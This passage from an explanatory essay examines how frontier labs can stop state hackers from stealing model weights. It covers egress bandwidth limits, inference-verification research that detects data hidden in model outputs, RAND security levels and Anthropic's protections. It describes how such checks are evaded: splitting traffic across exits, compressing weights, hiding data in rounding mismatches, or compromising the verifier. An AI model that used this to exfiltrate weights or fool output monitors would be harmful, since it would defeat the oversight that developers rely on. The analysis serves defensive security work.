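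Having several exits weakens the limit in the same way as compression. An intruder who can use 20 connections, each capped at 1 megabit per second, can send a different part of the file through each and finish in about nine days. With 10,000 servers, each with the same cap, it would take less than half an hour. The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving every site that holds a copy, including traffic from backups, log collection and the management network, because any of these could carry weights past a cap on the main connection.

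State groups are also patient, and the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days in some cases. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could send 4.3 terabytes in 400 days, more than twice the size of the model in the example. If the attacker compressed the weights 16-fold, the developer would have to limit total outbound traffic to about 29 kilobits per second to make the theft take 400 days. That limit would allow roughly 600 words of uncompressed text per second, which might be enough for a small research group but not for a public chatbot.

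*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theft lasting months or years can lose its value if the model is out of date by the time it ends. But replacing the model may not interrupt the theft, because the intruder may already have copied the old model to another internal machine. An old model may still be dangerous or commercially useful.

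### Checking the answers for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to keep a busy public language-model service running while reducing how much stolen data an intruder can hide in its answers. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same seed and check that the answer contains the expected tokens. If an intruder alters the answer to carry stolen data, some tokens won't match. Small differences in how chips round numbers also cause a few mismatches, so an intruder can still hide some data among them.

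In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the information in the answers available to a thief. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method protects only the channel it checks, so an intruder can avoid it by finding another way out or by also controlling the checking server. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, but publishing the method does not show that the company uses it.

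*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) extends the approach so that a defender can check after every answer without false alarms accumulating. The extended method still missed some attacks within 250 answers when the attacks carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 33 trillion tokens to send the 2-terabyte model compressed to a sixteenth of its size, but only about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,400 words, to send a 256-bit encryption key.

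Other valuable secrets are small too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. It lists 44 attack vectors and proposes a parallel set of five security levels. An egress limit does almost nothing to protect this know-how, so a state group that cannot get the weights out may still learn enough to improve its own country's models.

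### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's current protections fall under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which does not correspond exactly to RAND's level three. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, it described its egress controls as preliminary. They could block suspicious transfers, and the company expected eventually to make the limits low enough to prevent theft of the weights. The August 2026 risk report still lists egress limits among ten controls, along with two-party approval and network segmentation. According to ai.rud.is, the public version withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take without knowing the actual limit, the size of the models and the number of network exits.

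Anthropic has tightened its internal network since then. In April 2026 its security team concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses" and began a company-wide effort to catch up. The company reports that it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights, and made internal services verify each other before they communicate. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These are the right kinds of measures against an intruder who already has a foothold, but nobody outside the company has published a test of them.

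Anthropic's exclusion of state groups that use new chains of flaws matters more for zero-days. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of the company's scaling policy, which covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic's claim would therefore cover a state group that attacks thousands of companies through a known VPN flaw, but not one that saves a new chain of flaws for Anthropic.

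The critique argues that the claim is too broad even so. It takes corporate spies to include any working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds run Anthropic's models. It bases this argument on the policy's wording and the cloud companies' access, and does not report an actual theft. Encryption inside the chip would be valuable against this threat because a cloud company's staff could then run the servers without being able to read the weights.

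Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level four across the industry, but says it cannot commit to this unless competitors do the same. It argues that a careful company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful ones. Even if that is true, less protected weights are still exposed to theft by state groups.

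The recommended security level may also be too low. Anthropic wants it to stop even teams backed by top-tier states from causing catastrophic harm with stolen weights, but RAND's level four is meant to stop only most of these states' standard operations. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which is why the SL5 Task Force designed its standard around that case. The Task Force aims to make level five achievable by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the first models that need this protection may exist before the buildings and chips needed to provide it.
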